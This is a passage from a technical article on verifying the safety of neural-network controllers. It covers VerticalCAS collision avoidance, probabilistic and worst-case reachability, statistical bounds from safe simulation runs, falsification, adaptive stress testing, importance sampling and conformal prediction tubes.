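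In 2021, Akintunde and colleagues had already allowed all three accelerations at every step. Their method proved the system safe at −19.5 for each of the ten steps. At −22.5, it found a counterexample in which the controller issues CL1500 every second, the pilot accelerates at g/4 and the gap after three seconds is 97.725 ft. Their pilot model differs slightly from the 2026 one because the pilot stops accelerating whenever the aircraft complies with the current advisory, even if that advisory is new.

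### Probabilistic guarantees for collision avoidance

The modelled pilots always follow the advisory, although real pilots sometimes do not. If the model let the pilot accelerate downwards at g/3 whatever the advisory, an ownship descending at 19.5 ft/s with the intruder 133 ft below could be within 73 ft of the intruder after two seconds. No network could prevent that, so the worst-case verdict would be the same for every network.

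Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) raised a general form of this objection in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. As a model's assumptions become looser, some combination of accelerations will probably cause a collision, and reachability analysis then labels the system unsafe, however unlikely that combination is. They instead calculated an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision.

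The networks came from a version of VerticalCAS in which the intruder can also climb and descend. Each second, the intruder accelerates at −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability. The ownship's pilot responds one second late and accelerates against the advisory 20% of the time. After the advisory CL1500, for example, the pilot accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, and downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2.

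The recursion for P(s, k) needs a finite number of states, so the method works with cells and the advisories possible in each, as Julian and Kochenderfer's does. If a cell has several possible advisories, the method splits it into smaller ones, down to a minimum size. It then works out a probability for each cell:

P(c) = max over advisories possible in c of Σ pᵢ · (largest P among the cells that outcome i can reach)

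Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and cells that overlap the collision region have P = 1. The formula takes the maximum over advisories because the method treats every advisory found in a cell as possible throughout that cell, not because the pilot chooses among them. Both maxima can only raise the result, so it is an upper bound within the model.

The bound is useless when the cells are coarse. In a trial with the intruder's descent rate fixed at 90 ft/s, 340,000 cells gave an upper bound of 1, which holds for any probability. Katz and colleagues then split every cell from which a single outcome could lead to cells with very different probabilities. This increased the number of cells to 8.9 million and lowered the bound to 0.0305. They lowered it to 0.0268 by also splitting cells where the choice of advisory made a large difference.

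For the full model, the analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. It showed that the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0605 from any state with 40 seconds left before the loss of horizontal separation. The bound falls to 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". Simulations from various starting points showed a similar pattern with somewhat lower probabilities, as expected if the bound is correct and fairly tight.

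The 6% bound, which is high for an aircraft system, reflects a deliberately pessimistic model of the pilot and a network only loosely inspired by ACAS X. It also depends on the assumption that the pilot's responses are random and independent from one second to the next, which makes the chance of ten wrong responses in a row about one in ten million. A pilot who has misunderstood an advisory might well keep doing the wrong thing, which would make long runs of errors far more common. A worst-case model avoids such assumptions about frequency, but it has to exclude a disobedient pilot altogether or it cannot be used to assess the network.

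### Errors in what the controller senses

The models so far give the controller the true state. But sensors and the software that interprets them make errors, and a controller that acts on a wrong estimate may push the system in the wrong direction.

Take the earlier system x′ = 1.1x + u with u = −0.2x, in which a run from x = 1 never enters the forbidden set x ≥ 2. Now let the controller see x + e instead of x, where the error e can be anything between −m and m. The rule becomes

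x′ = 0.9x − 0.2e

The most dangerous error is always e = −m, which makes x look smaller than it is, so the controller pushes back too weakly. With this error at every step, x approaches 2m. With the same network and physics, the system is safe if m = 0.9, because x never exceeds 1.8, but if m = 1.2, x approaches 2.4 and enters the forbidden set at step 12.

Finding the most dangerous errors is harder in realistic systems. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the sensing error as the move of an adversary who wants the system to fail. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the forbidden set, with negative values inside it. The method calculates a value V(x, t), the smallest l that the adversary can bring about between time t and the end of the horizon. In a version with discrete steps,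 the calculation is

V(x, t) = min( l(x), min over e of V(next state, t + 1) )

and it runs backwards from V = l at the end of the horizon. If V is positive at the start, no allowed sequence of errors leads to failure. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability uses a differential equation to do the same in continuous time. A computer solves the equation on a grid of states, so the result also depends on whether the grid is fine enough.

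In the first test, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m from the centreline. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose bounds that contained a given share of them. With bounds containing up to 99.68% of the observed errors, they verified that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds from its initial state. With bounds containing 99.7%, the same steering formula was unsafe, although some other settings of its two parameters still passed.

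The 99.68% figure applies to individual images, so it is not the probability of a safe taxi. If each image independently had a 0.32% chance of producing an error outside the bounds, the chance of at least one such error in 100 images would be about 27%. Such an error might do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover a run that contains one.

In the second test, inspired by a NASA concept for a lunar mission, a rover drives among obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction, and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second, until the rover switches on its headlights. The controller is a neural network that imitates a planning algorithm. It is hard to find the sensing error that would most help the adversary against a network, so the method uses an open-loop verifier to bound the steering commands the network could give for any allowed error, then lets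 the adversary pick any command within these bounds. This gives the adversary more power than real sensing errors have, so the method may reject some safe starting states but, apart from grid error, accepts no unsafe ones.

The bounds took about 30 minutes to compute and the unsafe set another 20 seconds. For horizons of up to five seconds, the network had a larger unsafe set than the planner, partly because it imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because its bounds are loose. Lin and colleagues also ran the planner with random errors 10,000 times from each grid state. These runs missed many of the unsafe states that their method found, because random errors tend to cancel out over time, whereas an adversary can keep pushing in the same direction.

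A lighting rule was then based on calculations of how long the rover could safely drive without its headlights from each state. With this rule, the rover stayed safe when it started from points that had previously led to collisions.

### When outputs take effect

Most digital controllers, like the one for cruise control, hold each output until they compute the next. In a model with continuous feedback, the output instead follows every change in the state immediately.

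A controller can be safe if its output updates continuously but unsafe if it holds each output for a fixed time. Suppose x starts at 0.1 and changes at the rate u, the controller's output is u = −30x, and the forbidden set contains every state at least 1 away from zero. With continuous feedback, x shrinks smoothly toward zero and never enters the forbidden set. If the controller holds each output for 0.1 seconds, every step changes x by −3x, so the next value is −2x. The state then goes from 0.1 to −0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and 1.6, which is in the forbidden set.

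The single-pendulum problem in the ARCH-COMP report shows the opposite pattern. A neural network balances a ball on a rod and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The rod starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach hold the command constant between updates and verify the system. immrax, which supports only continuous feedback, falsifies it with a simulated run that starts at the largest angle and speed and is still outside the safe range after 0.5 seconds.

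Both verdicts can be correct, each for its own model. If the real device holds its commands, the violation immrax found doesn't apply to it. Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control (turning a rigid body such as a satellite) as another case where the timing assumption affects the result. However, the table in their report lists the immrax result for this case as falsified, while the text describes it as verified.

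The result also depends on the pilot's reaction time. In the ARCH-COMP version of VerticalCAS, the pilot responds to each advisory immediately. Suppose instead that the ownship keeps descending at 19.5 ft/s for the first second, and the pilot then accelerates upwards at g/3, the strongest response in the model. Even if the intruder starts 133 ft below, the gap after two seconds is only 99.4 ft. A one-second delay is therefore enough to make the system unsafe at −19.5 ft/s, the only climb rate at which it passed under both rules.

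### What the model leaves out

A proof doesn't cover behaviour that the model leaves out, and an omission can be hard to spot. In one ARCH-COMP problem, a small vehicle has to reach a target within ten seconds, with an error of up to 0.0001 in its acceleration. The problem statement bounds the error but doesn't require it to stay constant. JuliaReach treats the error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies during the run.

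The omission probably makes little difference here, because an error this small can directly change the speed by at most 0.001 in ten seconds. But JuliaReach's developers report that the vehicle reaches the target only at the last moment, which leaves little room for additional error.

In other systems, the difference between constant and varying disturbances is large. Take a weight on a frictionless spring with acceleration −x + w, where x is its position and w is a disturbance. If it starts at rest at x = 0 and w is constant, it never moves more than 2w from its starting point. If w can change sign at the end of every swing, each push adds to the motion, and the weight reaches 2w on the first swing, 4w on the second, 6w on the third, and so on. If the forbidden set begins 5w from the starting point, a safety proof for constant disturbances would be valid for any length of time, but a varying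 disturbance of the same size could drive the weight into the forbidden set in under ten seconds.

VerticalCAS also has an omission of this kind. Akintunde and colleagues explain that an advisory such as "do not descend" lets the pilot choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, but they replaced this interval with three values. An acceleration between two of these values leads to a state that the proof did not examine, where the network might issue a different advisory. A proof for the whole interval would cover such states, but each state would then have infinitely many successors.

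## What a sample of safe runs shows

Engineers who can't cover every run can simulate a random sample instead. If no run in the sample enters the forbidden set, the result supports an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run, but not the conclusion that no unsafe run exists.

### From zero failures to a bound

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers drew N runs independently from a probability distribution D.
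2. None of these runs was unsafe.
3. Therefore, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability p that a run drawn from D is unsafe is at most about ln(1/δ)/N.

D is a rule for generating runs at random. It must assign probabilities to the initial states and to everything the environment can choose. The number δ is the risk of error the engineers accept (0.05 for 95% confidence), and ln is the natural logarithm.

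A single run is safe with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs are all safe with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This shrinks as p grows. Once it drops below δ, a sample without failures would be too unlikely for the engineers to accept that value of p. The largest value they can't exclude satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/N)

Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), this value is at most ln(1/δ)/N, and the two are almost equal for large N. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) = ln(20) is about 2.996, so p is at most about 0.0003.

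Medical researchers use the same calculation when a trial records no cases of a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, apply it to a cancer drug that damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, the rate with that treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. They also warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no side effects. When none of N patients has a side effect, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/N, known to doctors as the "rule of three". This limit is not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is.

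A similar bound exists for samples that contain failures. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use the binomial distribution for this. If k of the N runs are unsafe, p is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With k = 0, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains, which is the earlier formula. For 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.00030 with no failures, 0.00047 with one and 0.00063 with two.

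Lin and Bansal set δ to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes the chance of a misleading sample negligible. For 10,000 runs without failures, this raises the bound only from 0.0003 to 0.0037. Lowering the bound takes far more runs than raising the confidence, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the bound. To show that p is below one in a billion at 95% confidence, engineers need about three billion runs without a failure.

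### What the confidence level means

The confidence level describes the procedure, not the particular system under test. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) interprets the confidence level of a related method to mean that, if engineers repeated the whole procedure many times with new data, at most a fraction δ of the resulting bounds would be wrong.

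The 95% confidence in this bound is different from a 95% probability that a particular controller satisfies it. Suppose a company builds 1,000 controllers, of which 999 fail on a given run with probability 0.0004 and one never fails, and tests each on 10,000 runs. A faulty controller has about a 1.8% chance of completing the test without a failure, so about 18 faulty controllers pass along with the perfect one. The upper bound of 0.0003 on the failure probability is then wrong for about 18 of the 19 controllers that passed, although fewer than 2% of all the tests produced a wrong bound. To estimate the probability that a passing controller meets the bound, the company would also need to know how common faulty controllers were before the test.

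A team can run into the same problem if it retrains its controller after every failed test and keeps the first version that passes. If every version has p = 0.0004, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is about 31%, even when each is tested on new random runs.

### What the premises require

The runs must be independent. Suppose a team combines each of 100 wind recordings with 100 starting positions, which makes 10,000 runs. If the wind alone determines whether a run is safe, the team has carried out only 100 independent tests, and the bound is about 0.03 instead of 0.0003.

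The simulator must also detect unsafe runs. For trials that report no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to simulated runs. A simulator that checks only whole steps would miss the violation in the VerticalCAS run in which the vertical gap falls to 99.3 ft between two steps. And 10,000 safe runs of ten steps put no limit on the probability of a failure at step 11.

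The bound applies to D, so its usefulness depends on how closely D matches the conditions of use. If no group of runs is more than ten times as common in use as under D, the probability of an unsafe run in use is at most ten times the bound, or 0.003 in the example. The sample gives no bound for situations that D never generates.

### From "rarely" to "never"

A sample of 10,000 safe runs does not prove that no unsafe run exists. The bound on p is greater than zero for every finite N, so it never shows that p = 0. Even p = 0 would not rule out an unsafe run. If D picks the starting position uniformly from an interval, each position has probability zero, so p can be 0 even if the run from one of them is unsafe.

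No analysis of a finite list of safe runs alone can show that a system is safe from all of its infinitely many possible starting positions. For any such list, we can describe a second system that produces exactly the same runs but is unsafe from a position not on the list. Someone who has only the list can't tell which of the two systems produced it.

A sample can miss unsafe runs because they are rare, because the network is nonlinear, or because the environment is nondeterministic. These causes often occur together but call for different remedies.

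#### Rarity

Suppose p is 0.000001. The probability that 100,000 independent runs are all safe is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

so the sample will probably contain no unsafe run. The engineers would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

VerticalCAS can produce this value of p. In the earlier example with 27 three-step paths, four of them unsafe, suppose that each second the pilot accelerates at g/3 with probability 0.999 and at g/4 with probability 0.001. The aircraft then enter the forbidden set only if the pilot chooses g/4 in both of the first two seconds, which has a probability of 0.001², or one in a million.

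When the pilot chose among all three accelerations with equal probability, p was 0.148, and 20 runs would have had a 96% chance of revealing the problem. The network, the aircraft and the unsafe sequences were the same in both cases, so how rare a failure is depends on D as well as on the system. Engineers can therefore sometimes expose a rare failure by sampling from a different distribution.

If D accurately describes the real environment, a failure rate of one in a million may be acceptable. But 100,000 safe runs only give an upper bound of about 0.00003, which is 30 times as high.

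#### Nonlinearity

If a controller is linear, with u = ax + b, its outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 determine a and b, and therefore its output everywhere. Samples of a ReLU network don't determine its outputs at other inputs in this way, because its graph can bend between any two samples.

Three hidden units are enough to build a narrow spike:

u = 10,000 · max(0, x − 0.3704) − 20,000 · max(0, x − 0.3705) + 10,000 · max(0, x − 0.3706)

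The output is zero except in a spike 0.0002 wide. The output rises from zero at x = 0.3704 to 1 at x = 0.3705 and falls back to zero at x = 0.3706.

Suppose this network steers an agent that starts on a track, at a position x between 0 and 1. Its sideways offset y is zero at the start and changes by the rule y′ = y + u, and the forbidden set is y > 0. The agent leaves the track in the first step if it starts inside the spike and otherwise gets through that step safely. If engineers test 1,000 starting positions drawn uniformly from the interval, all of them miss the spike with probability

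(1 − 0.0002)^1,000 ≈ 0.82

Evenly spaced positions can be worse. The 1,001 positions 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1 always miss this spike, because none of them lies between 0.3704 and 0.3706. Positions less than 0.0002 apart would always hit it, but the engineers would have to know the spike's width to choose that spacing.

With one input, about 15,000 random samples give a 95% chance of hitting the spike. Each VerticalCAS network has three inputs. An unsafe region that spans 0.0002 of each input's range would occupy 8 parts in a trillion of the input space, and a billion uniform samples would miss it with probability 0.99.

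Training doesn't rule out such a spike, because it also uses a finite set of examples. A proven limit on how fast the output can change would restrict how far it can rise between neighbouring samples, but engineers have to derive that limit from the network's weights, not from the samples.

#### Nondeterminism

Even with a fixed starting state and a well-understood network, the environment can have too many choice sequences to sample reliably. The earlier tree with three choices at each of ten steps has 59,049 sequences. Suppose exactly one is unsafe, and engineers simulate 10,000 runs in which the environment makes each choice at random with equal probability. They miss the unsafe sequence with probability

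(1 − 1/59,049)^10,000 ≈ 0.84

To have a 95% chance of finding the unsafe sequence, the engineers need about 177,000 random runs, three times the 59,049 it takes to try every sequence once. Random sampling takes more runs because it repeats sequences. After 59,049 random runs, the engineers have typically tried only about 63% of the sequences.

*Missing data as data* explains that a count of zero can't establish that something doesn't exist, but it is stronger evidence when the sample covers nearly the whole population. If the engineers have tried 99% of the sequences without repetition, about 590 are left, and any of them could be unsafe. If they try all 59,049 and find every one safe, they have proved that the agent can't reach a forbidden state from this starting state within this horizon. The computation grows quickly, though, since 20 steps give about 3.5 billion sequences.

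A more serious problem is that the model includes no probabilities, so the engineers who sampled uniformly had to invent them. Under their distribution, the unsafe sequence has a probability of about 0.000017, and the bound of 0.0003 from 10,000 safe runs is correct. But an opponent who knows the sequence can choose it every time, which makes the probability of failure 1.

This can happen even if the environment isn't hostile. Suppose the unsafe sequence is a pilot making the weakest allowed response at all ten steps. If one pilot in a hundred habitually responds that way, the failure rate is at least 1%, more than 30 times the bound.

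Sensor errors can follow a pattern too. In the earlier system x′ = 0.9x − 0.2e, a constant error of −1.2 brings x into the forbidden set (x ≥ 2). If engineers instead draw each error uniformly and independently between −1.2 and 1.2, after many steps x varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so the forbidden set is more than six standard deviations away. They would almost never see a failure in simulation, but a badly calibrated sensor could make the same error at every step.

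### When sampling is the better choice

To use sampling, engineers only have to run the system, or a simulator of it, and observe what happens. They don't need access to the network's weights or equations. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers use sampling to check learned safety certificates, which are neural networks trained to mark the states from which an agent can stay safe. These networks are approximations, so their answers come with no guarantee. Engineers therefore draw independent starting states from the region the certificate marks as safe, simulate the agent from each and count the failures, treating both the certificate and the controller as black boxes.

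The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of state variables. The formula contains only N, the number of failures, the bound and the confidence level, so 10,000 safe runs give the same bound for a system with three state variables as for one with 300. Each run may take longer to simulate in the larger system, but the work grows much faster with the number of variables if a method divides the state space into a grid. A grid with 100 values for each of nine variables has 10¹⁸ points.

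Lin and Bansal studied three cars trying to avoid colliding with one another. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading. That makes nine state variables, too many for traditional grid methods, so they used DeepReach, which trains a neural network to identify the safe starting states. An earlier sampling method could only certify a region in which no sampled run failed, and a few errors by the network forced that region to be small. Lin and Bansal allowed some failures and accounted for them with the binomial formula. The guaranteed safe share of the region fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, while the region's volume grew by about 45%. For many purposes that would be a good trade, but the new guarantee allows up to 0.026% of the region to be unsafe, or 260 starting states per million.

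In a stochastic environment, engineers often want a limit on the probability of failure anyway, and sampling can be quicker than the ten-day computation by Katz and colleagues. If the collision probability in their version of VerticalCAS were about 0.05 for some starting state, 10,000 simulated encounters would estimate it to within about half a percentage point. But the estimate would apply only to that starting state, whereas their bound covers many.

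Engineers can sometimes do without a formula for D. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks test runs by a score. With 99 test runs, for example, the next run has at least a 95% probability of scoring no higher than the 95th-lowest test score. Engineers don't need to know the distribution of starting states and disturbances, as long as the next run comes from the same source as the test runs. Recorded flights could serve as test runs if future flights resemble them.

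Sampling is also useful for a single execution of a network. *SAVER* (2024), a Python toolbox, uses it to check whether a network with random inputs produces outputs in a safe set with at least a required probability. If any sampled run of a closed-loop system is unsafe, that run is a counterexample, and engineers don't need statistics to interpret it.

### The draft ISO/IEC standard

Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving this requires formal analysis, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC's 2023 standard on formal methods. The companion draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3, dates from December 2025, and its public enquiry closed on 28 April 2026.

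In this draft, ISO/IEC describes reachability as a variation of stability or sensitivity in which the agent runs in a loop. Stability and sensitivity tests treat each input as independent, whereas the inputs in a reachability test form a coherent sequence of an agent's actions over time. ISO/IEC warns that, because neural networks are nonlinear, sampling can miss sequences that lead to the specified states. The risk is greatest when the environment is nondeterministic and also responds nonlinearly. ISO/IEC adds that the probability of the missed sequences is difficult to assess.

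In a stochastic environment with a known distribution, the zero-failure bound limits the total probability of all unsafe runs, including those the sample missed, however nonlinear the network is. The bound doesn't cover missed sequences in a nondeterministic environment, because they have no defined probability.

The ISO/IEC draft recommends statistical methods for reachability only if the output space has few enough dimensions and the sample has enough sequences to cover the possibilities properly. It gives no figures for either condition. The restriction makes sense if the aim is to cover the sequences themselves. VerticalCAS, for example, has nine advisories, so about 3.5 billion output sequences are conceivable over ten steps, although many may never occur. But the number of dimensions doesn't matter for bounding a probability alone.

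ISO/IEC considers targeted tests especially useful for properties such as reachability. Under the draft, an organisation sets a threshold for these tests in advance, and the system passes if its measured failure rate is lower. Taken alone, this rule ignores the size of the sample. With a threshold of 1%, a system would pass after ten safe runs, which show only that the failure rate is below about 26% at 95% confidence. It takes 299 safe runs to show that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence.

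## Guided search and statistical reachable sets

With plain sampling, most runs come nowhere near the forbidden set. Engineers can instead use the result of each run to choose the next, so that the search moves towards failures. They can also use sampled runs to construct a set that a new run will probably stay inside.

### Steering runs towards the forbidden set

Falsification is a search for one run that enters the forbidden set. It needs a score for how close each run came, which researchers call the run's robustness. For VerticalCAS, a suitable score is the smallest vertical gap at any step, minus 100 ft:

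ρ = min over steps k of ( |h(k)| − 100 )

A run with a score ρ of 5 stayed 5 ft clear of the forbidden set, and a run with a score of zero or less entered it. An optimiser changes the initial state and the environment's choices to minimise ρ, and simulates a run after each change.

Take the earlier example in which the intruder starts 129 ft below, the ownship is descending at 22.5 ft/s, and the pilot responds to CL1500 at g/3 with probability 0.999 and at g/4 with probability 0.001. A very simple optimiser starts with g/3 in all three seconds, tries weakening each response in turn, keeps the best change and repeats:

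| Pilot's accelerations | Score (ft) |
|---|---|
| g/3, g/3, g/3 | 5.5 |
| g/4, g/3, g/3 | 1.4 |
| g/3, g/4, g/3 | 4.1 |
| g/3, g/3, g/4 | 5.5 |
| g/4, g/4, g/3 | −0.9 |

The fifth run is a counterexample. Random sampling would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

This example is easy because each weak response in the first two seconds lowers the score a little. In the earlier example of a network with a narrow spike, every starting position outside the spike gets the same score, so the optimiser has nothing to guide it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that such scores are generally neither smooth nor convex, because they contain nested minima and maxima and the simulated system is complex. A non-convex score can have several low points, and an optimiser may settle in one that is still above zero. Engineers therefore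 often use methods that need no derivatives, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse run to escape from a low point.

A search that finds no counterexample proves nothing about untested runs. It also doesn't support the zero-failure bound on the probability of an unsafe run, because that bound requires independent runs drawn from a fixed distribution, and an optimiser chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones.

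### Looking for the likeliest failure

If the optimiser continued, it would reach g/4 in all three seconds, with a score of −2.3. This is the most severe violation, but its probability is one in a billion, whereas the probability of g/4, g/4, g/3 is about one in a million. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure instead of the most severe.

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the learner chooses what the environment does at each step. The simulator carries out that action, lets the system under test respond, and returns the action's likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. The learner doesn't need access to the simulator's internal workings.

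The reward at each step is typically the logarithm of the choice's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more likely runs get a higher total reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) sets out the standard version, in which a failure usually adds zero to the total, and ending without one subtracts d, the distance by which the run missed a failure.

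The two parts of the reward need balancing. In the VerticalCAS example, with d in feet, the safe run with g/3 throughout would receive about −5.5 and the most likely failure about −13.8, so training would favor the safe run. Multiplying the miss distance by ten gives the failure the higher reward.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of an ACAS X prototype in an aircraft encounter simulator. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers gave to the ACAS X team. They also ran a differential version of the search to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the existing collision-avoidance system. The comparison gave them more confidence that ACAS X would be safer, and the results became part of its certification case. In this case, the search was valuable mainly because it found failures that engineers could examine one by one.

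### Estimating a small probability

The likeliest failure doesn't determine the total probability of failure, because many less likely ones may add up to more. Importance sampling estimates the total. Engineers draw runs from a proposal distribution q, under which failures are common, and then correct for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability of run x and q(x) is its probability under the proposal, the estimate from N runs is

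p̂ = (1/N) · Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the runs that fail

Each failure counts for less if the proposal made it more likely than it really is.

In the VerticalCAS example, a run fails exactly when the pilot chooses g/4 in both of the first two seconds. Let the proposal choose g/4 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.001 in each of these seconds. Every failing run then has the weight

(0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004

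About a quarter of the runs will fail. If 246 out of 1,000 do, the estimate is 0.246 × 0.000004, or 0.00000098, close to the true value of one in a million. The standard error is about 5.5% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 330 million runs for the same precision.

The proposal has to give some probability to every possible failure, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states explicitly, but this isn't enough in practice. Suppose the engineers make g/4 more likely only in the first second and leave its probability at 0.001 in the next. Every failure is still possible, but there is a 61% chance that 1,000 runs contain no failures, which would make the estimate zero.

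Engineers rarely know in advance which choices lead to failure, so they often have to learn the proposal from earlier runs. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) does this with a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns simple random numbers into realistic disturbances. The method searches for failures among the simple numbers. Its tests include autonomous racing and a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) presents an estimator whose error bound holds for a finite number of runs.

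### RampoNN: using reachability to narrow the search

A falsifier wastes computation when it searches runs that a reachability calculation could have ruled out. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) combines falsification with reachability analysis. It tests controllers that are ordinary programs, not neural networks, but uses neural networks to model the physical system and calculate the score.

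A program with four branches can take about a million different paths through ten steps. RampoNN deals with them in groups:

1. A solver finds the range of commands that each branch of the program can produce.
2. The tool builds a tree of branch sequences. For each partial sequence, it calculates an interval that contains the score of every run that begins that way.
3. If the whole interval is above zero, all these runs are safe, and the tool discards the sequence with all its continuations. If the whole interval is below zero, they all violate the requirement. Otherwise, the tool extends the sequence by another step.
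4. An existing falsifier, S-TaLiRo, searches the full-length sequences that remain uncertain.

The tool can discard many sequences only if its intervals are tight. Tsujio and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with Bernstein polynomials, whose coefficients directly give bounds on their values. For a model of a car engine with five layers of 2,048 units, the box that the tool computed around the network's outputs had 20 times the volume of a box around sampled outputs. For a ReLU network of the same shape, the factor was about 18,700. (The paper's text puts the excess volume for the Bernstein network at 19%, but the volumes in its table give 1,901%.)

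The tests used horizons of two to ten steps on a water tank and the car engine, with a limit of three hours per run. S-TaLiRo alone ran out of time without finding the violations deep in the tree, and a ReLU version of RampoNN found no violations. RampoNN found the most, including some in the ten-step engine problem that no other tool found, and it cut the time needed by up to 98.27%.

They also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller, which had to keep the car below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. The tool took 40 seconds to find a violation in the first version. The second version added a branch for speeds above 80 mph, and within about a minute RampoNN found a new violation in the switch to that branch. It searched the third version for 17 minutes and found no violations.

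That last result is only partly a proof. S-TaLiRo found no violations in the few sequences that were still uncertain, but it can miss violations, so those sequences are not proven safe. For the discarded sequences, the proof assumes a bound on the difference between the neural network and the real engine.

### From calibration runs to a tube

Sampled runs can also show where a system usually goes. Conformal prediction, which appeared earlier as a way of ranking test runs, can turn them into a tube, a series of sets with one for each step. The basic version works as follows:

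1. Choose a model that predicts the whole run from its initial state. The model doesn't have to be accurate.
2. Simulate n new calibration runs, independently and from the same distribution as future runs.
3. Score each run by its largest prediction error at any step. If the state has several components, divide each error by a typical size first, so that feet and radians become comparable.
4. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted probability of leaving the tube. Call it q.
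5. At each step, let the tube contain everything within q of the prediction.

A new run stays inside the tube at every step with probability at least 1 − α, because its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. To cover a whole set of initial states, engineers enclose all the model's predictions and widen that enclosure by q.

Because each run has a single score, the number of calibration runs needed doesn't depend on the horizon. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) used 20,000 calibration runs to build a 99.99% tube over 100 steps for a quadcopter with a neural-network controller and 12 state variables. An earlier method that treated each variable at each step separately would have needed at least 24 million runs.

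#### The average tube and the tube in hand

The probability 1 − α is an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might have drawn, so the true probability for the tube they built may be lower. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that with 100 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the true probability is below 95% for 43.6% of samples.

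The engineers use a stricter version that takes a higher score from the sorted list. It guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that their particular tube contains a new run with probability at least 1 − α. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to α. If α and δ are both 5%, 59 calibration runs are enough when they take the largest score. This is the same as the zero-failure calculation, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

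The holdout method is simpler. Engineers build a set any way they like, simulate fresh runs, count how many leave the set and apply the binomial formula. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compared it with conformal prediction on a chaotic oscillator. With 1,500 test runs and δ set to one in a billion, the holdout method gave an average upper bound of 2.26% on the probability of leaving the set, and conformal prediction gave 2.80%. With 15,000 runs, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%.

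Conformal prediction did worse because its error rate has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Using the observed number of violations requires a correction, which Dietrich and colleagues say Lin and Bansal left out of their conformal argument. The binomial formula doesn't need this correction if the set is fixed before the test. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions, and consider conformal prediction more useful for improving a poor set.

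### When real runs differ from simulated ones

Like the zero-failure bound, these guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the runs, and a real system may behave differently from its simulator.

Hashemi and colleagues allow the distributions of simulated and real runs to differ by a limited total variation distance τ, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A tube that contains a simulated run with probability 1 − α contains a real run with probability at least 1 − α − τ. Engineers therefore have to build a tube for about 99.5% of simulated runs to guarantee 77% coverage of real runs when τ may be as large as 0.225.

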